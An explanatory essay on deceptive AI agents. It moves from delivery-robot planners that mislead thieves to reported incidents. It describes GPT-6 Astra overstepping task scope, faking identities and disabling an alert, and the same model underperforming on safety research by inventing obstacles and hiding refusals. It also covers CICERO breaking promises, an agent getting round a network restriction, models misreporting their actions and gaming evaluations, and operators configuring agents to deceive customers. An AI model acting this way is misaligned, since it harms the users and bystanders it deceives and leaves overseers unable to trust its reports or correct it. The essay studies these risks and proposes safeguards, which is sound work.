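Suppose a delivery robot passes 1,000 people a day, and two of them want to rob it. Its detector recognises 95 per cent of thieves but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On an average day the robot will try to mislead about two thieves and ten harmless people, so 84 per cent of its targets are harmless. Even with a detector that flags only one harmless person in 1,000, the share is about a third.

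A fixed list of people the agent may mislead avoids relying on the detector. A person writes the list in advance, and the agent behaves honestly towards everyone who isn't on it. On a public street, the list would have to name situations instead of people, such as when the robot is carrying cash along a particular stretch of road.

A planner can build the list into its search. For each observer i who isn't on it, the planner requires at every step that:

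Pᵢ(true goal) ≥ Pᵢ(decoy)

On the two-goal grid, if a bystander starts out undecided, this rule excludes every route that goes left of the middle column. It still allows the agent to walk up to (0,6) and then right. The bystander may be unsure for six steps, but she never has reason to favour the wrong goal. Thieves who see the same steps have no reason to favour it either, so the agent can only keep them unsure of its goal.

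A language model may not keep to a list it is given as an instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity tasks with a limited scope. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra went beyond that scope and completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0 for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

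Some of these attacks involved deceiving people outside the exercise. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. It also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The developers were simulated, but in a real attack they would have been bystanders. Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went ahead anyway, so it hadn't mistaken the developers for adversaries.

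When the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially, though full attacks still happened occasionally. A written list helps, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that a planner's search can.

### Mistakes that deception hides

People can often spot an honest agent's mistakes from its behaviour. Suppose a robot on the same grid should go to (4,6), but its records wrongly list its goal as (−4,6). If it takes a direct route that starts to the left, its operator can see the error after one step, when the cost formula with β at 1 gives (−4,6) a probability of 0.88.

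If the robot is also trying to mislead thieves, it will treat (4,6) as the decoy. It walks right to (2,0), up to (2,6) and then back to the left. The formula ranks the correct place first for the first nine steps and the wrong one first only from step 11 of 14. Knowing that the robot feints hardly helps an operator, because she can explain away any odd movement as part of the trick.

The hidden defender described earlier has a similar weakness. If it mistakes a new engineer for an intruder and gives her useless passwords, she can't complain about it because she won't know it exists.

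A separate channel for honest reports would let the operator catch such errors, though it wouldn't prevent them. Before setting out, the robot would send her its real goal and its reasons for thinking someone is an adversary. The message should come straight from the data the planner uses, because a program that composes reports to suit the situation could mislead the operator too.

The agent also shouldn't be able to switch the channel off. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* describes an agent inside OpenAI that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and disabled a security alert. It seems to have misunderstood the instruction without intending to hide anything, but the people who relied on the alert still lost it.

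### Turning the agent against the people it serves

The planner for the delivery truck needs two sensor models, one for the ally and one for the adversary. If the company enters a customer's sensor model in place of the adversary's, the same search will choose loads that hide from the customer which goods she is getting. The company doesn't have to change any code, and the program can't detect that the model belongs to a paying customer.

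With a language model, the operator can do this in a few sentences of private instructions. Cohen and colleagues did so with their sales agent, giving it reasons both to hide and to admit that a product was unsuitable. They recorded how well agents kept such secrets, among other outcomes, and debriefed the human participants afterwards, which a real customer can't expect. The experiment shows that such an agent is easy to set up, but it didn't measure how often companies do so.

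*AI Deception* lists fraud and election tampering among the possible misuses of deceptive AI systems, which could run scams tailored to each victim. The paper also warns that companies may build such systems into their management and become more deceptive as a result.

When a chatbot misleads someone, it may be unclear who is responsible. In *Deceptive AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and Sarkadi (2023) ask how to divide the blame among the user, the chatbot, its developer and the company that runs it. They point out that people may blame the chatbot itself because it seems to have intentions. Companies also exaggerate what their chatbots can do, which makes users more willing to trust a false answer.

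A record that inspectors could examine later would help settle such disputes. For a planner, it should contain the true goal, the decoys, the observer model and the name of whoever approved them. An inspector could then rerun the program and see whom it was set up to mislead. Thieves could rerun it too, so the operator would have to seal the record until it was no longer useful to them.

A language model's record should include its private instructions as well as the conversation, so that an inspector can compare what the agent knew with what it told the customer. Someone other than the operator should keep the record, and customers need a way to request an inspection. Zhan and colleagues recommend regular audits and cite those of Kai, a mental-health chatbot, although Kai's audits check for bias.

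### Written objectives and learned habits

Anyone who can read a deceptive planner's input can find the false target. On the grid, it is the decoy at (−4,6), and without it the program plans an ordinary route. An agent that learns from rewards may have no false target in its input, because it can learn that misleading others earns reward. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players can't see the whole map. According to *AI Deception*, it learned to send forces to places it did not intend to attack.

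A reward can favour misleading people even when the designer wants honesty. Suppose a language model fails at a coding task during training. A grader gives it a score of s if it falsely reports success and gets away with it, and h if it admits the failure. With probability q, the grader catches a false report and deducts f. On average, a false report earns more than an honest one when:

(1 − q)s − qf > h, or q < (s − h) / (s + f)

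The table gives the break-even share of false reports caught when s = 1. If the grader catches a smaller share, training rewards lying.

| Score for admitting failure (h) | Penalty for a false report (f) | Share the grader must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% |

In this example, giving more credit for an honest admission works better than tripling the penalty. Gulf News' *AI that lies?* mentions that punishment may also teach models to lie more subtly. If training removes the clumsy lies and the grader catches only one in ten of the rest, a false report earns 0.6 on average even with a penalty of 3, compared with 0.2 for an honest one.

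OpenAI found a possible case of such a reward in its own training. Mowshowitz quotes the company's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. Astra added unnecessary steps, dropped solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capabilities version.

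According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI discovered a grading tool that scored hidden refusals higher than open ones. OpenAI's engineers also suspect that safety training had accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding controversial topics.

Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the poor work was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats these tasks as dubious but avoids refusing them openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation. The false obstacles could still lead a researcher to abandon a method that worked. They may also count as deception under the definition in *AI Deception*, which requires a regular pattern of creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, but doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions.

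### CICERO and its promises

CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe. Players negotiate privately before moving and don't have to keep their promises. CICERO's planner chose its moves, and its language model wrote messages to go with them.

Experienced players expect lies in Diplomacy, but Meta wanted an honest agent. Its developers trained the agent, CICERO, on a "truthful" subset of their data and taught it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. They described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

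*AI Deception* uses game transcripts to dispute this account. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was reassured, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

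Meta's training method would allow CICERO to make a sincere promise and then break it after its plans changed. This could explain the attack on Russia. The promise to England is harder to explain this way, because CICERO had already discussed the invasion with Germany. A record of the plan behind every message would have answered the question, but the messages alone don't show which moves the planner expected when CICERO made the promise.

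After a technical fault kept CICERO offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Matching messages to planned moves does not prevent a lie like this, because no planned move could contradict it.

The critics chose their examples to show what CICERO could do, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it lied. But if the promise to England was as false as it looks, they are enough to refute the claim that CICERO would never lie. They also show how a designer can make one kind of statement more honest and leave the rest unchecked.

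### Whether deceptive training spreads

A route planner that takes misleading routes won't also produce false progress reports unless someone connects the planner to the reporting system. A language model, however, uses the same learned parameters for everything it writes, so training it on one task may change how it behaves on another.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that openly available models trained on bad answers in narrow fields, such as insecure computer code and wrong medical advice, became less honest in unrelated situations, including ones that put them under pressure to lie. When bad answers made up just 1 per cent of the training data for an ordinary task, honest behaviour fell by more than 20 per cent. A simulated assistant that learned from its conversations with users also became more dishonest when only 10 per cent of those users were biased.

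The results show that dishonesty can spread from a small amount of bad training data. They are weaker evidence about an agent that learns to bluff in a game, because giving harmful medical advice betrays the person who asked for it, while bluffing within the rules does not betray the other players. A model might learn that difference, or it might learn only that misleading people is rewarded.

*Lies We Can See* doesn't show whether training a model on a game that rewards hiding makes it less honest when it reports on its work, because the study compared different models playing an impostor game, not the same model before and after training. A direct test would train one copy of a model on a game that rewards hiding and another on a version with nothing to hide, then ask both to report on a failed piece of work. Until such tests give reassuring results, a developer could keep the model that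 plays the game separate from the one that writes reports.

Astra's hidden refusals suggest that unwanted behavior can also come from well-intentioned training. If OpenAI's engineers are right, the model learned to avoid harmful topics without saying so, and then did the same with researchers doing legitimate work.

### Training that reduces deception

Training can also make models less deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models in dialogues deceived their listeners in about 26 per cent of turns, even when their instructions seemed harmless. The researchers then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to discourage deception, and report 77.6 per cent less of it than in other models trained to follow instructions. Rewarding whole conversations makes sense because a speaker can create a false impression over several statements, none of which is a lie by itself.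 Both speakers in these dialogues were language models, so the improvement might be smaller or larger in conversations with people.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried a different method called deliberative alignment, in which the model reviews written rules against deception before it answers. Dataconomy's *OpenAI research finds AI models can scheme and deliberately deceive users* (2025) reports that their study used simulated environments to look for models that behaved well on the surface while concealing their real aims. With the new method, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model.

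The drop is large, but it comes from one generation of models in tests that the researchers designed. Astra's invented obstacles appeared a year later in a newer OpenAI model, in a kind of work where its researchers hadn't expected them.

### What OpenAI reported up to December 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra's invented obstacles don't contradict that result, because OpenAI's automatic monitors hadn't flagged them as misbehaviour.

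On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's own testing, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. OpenAI had also paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent got round a network restriction, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that incident involved a different model.

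Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. An agent that exceeds its permissions could also be less honest, because it has more to leave out of its report. The published accounts don't establish whether this is why the model misreported its actions.

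OpenAI decided to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to find the root cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The formula above suggests this will work only if the grader can tell an accurate report from a merely convincing one.

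The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, list the deception tests "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". By 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also listed "Blocker Deception", a name that matches the false obstacles OpenAI's researchers had found.

The problem remained when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Omitting an obstacle is a milder fault than inventing one, but a user who isn't told about a failed step may rely on unfinished work.

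Gray Swan, an outside company, tests models for a related fault, exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra over 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model, and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can evidently do its tasks without cheating and still give an incomplete account of them, so a low rate of one fault is weak evidence about the other.

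In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the November edition of OpenAI's written rules for model behavior with the previous edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The difficulty seems to be getting models to follow the rules.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. According to HeadTopics, the audits found models that made up substitute data without telling the user. The audits can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI also acknowledges that more capable models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their test results may not match their behaviour elsewhere.

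Four outside organisations have begun to check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site under rules on conflicts of interest and what they may publish.
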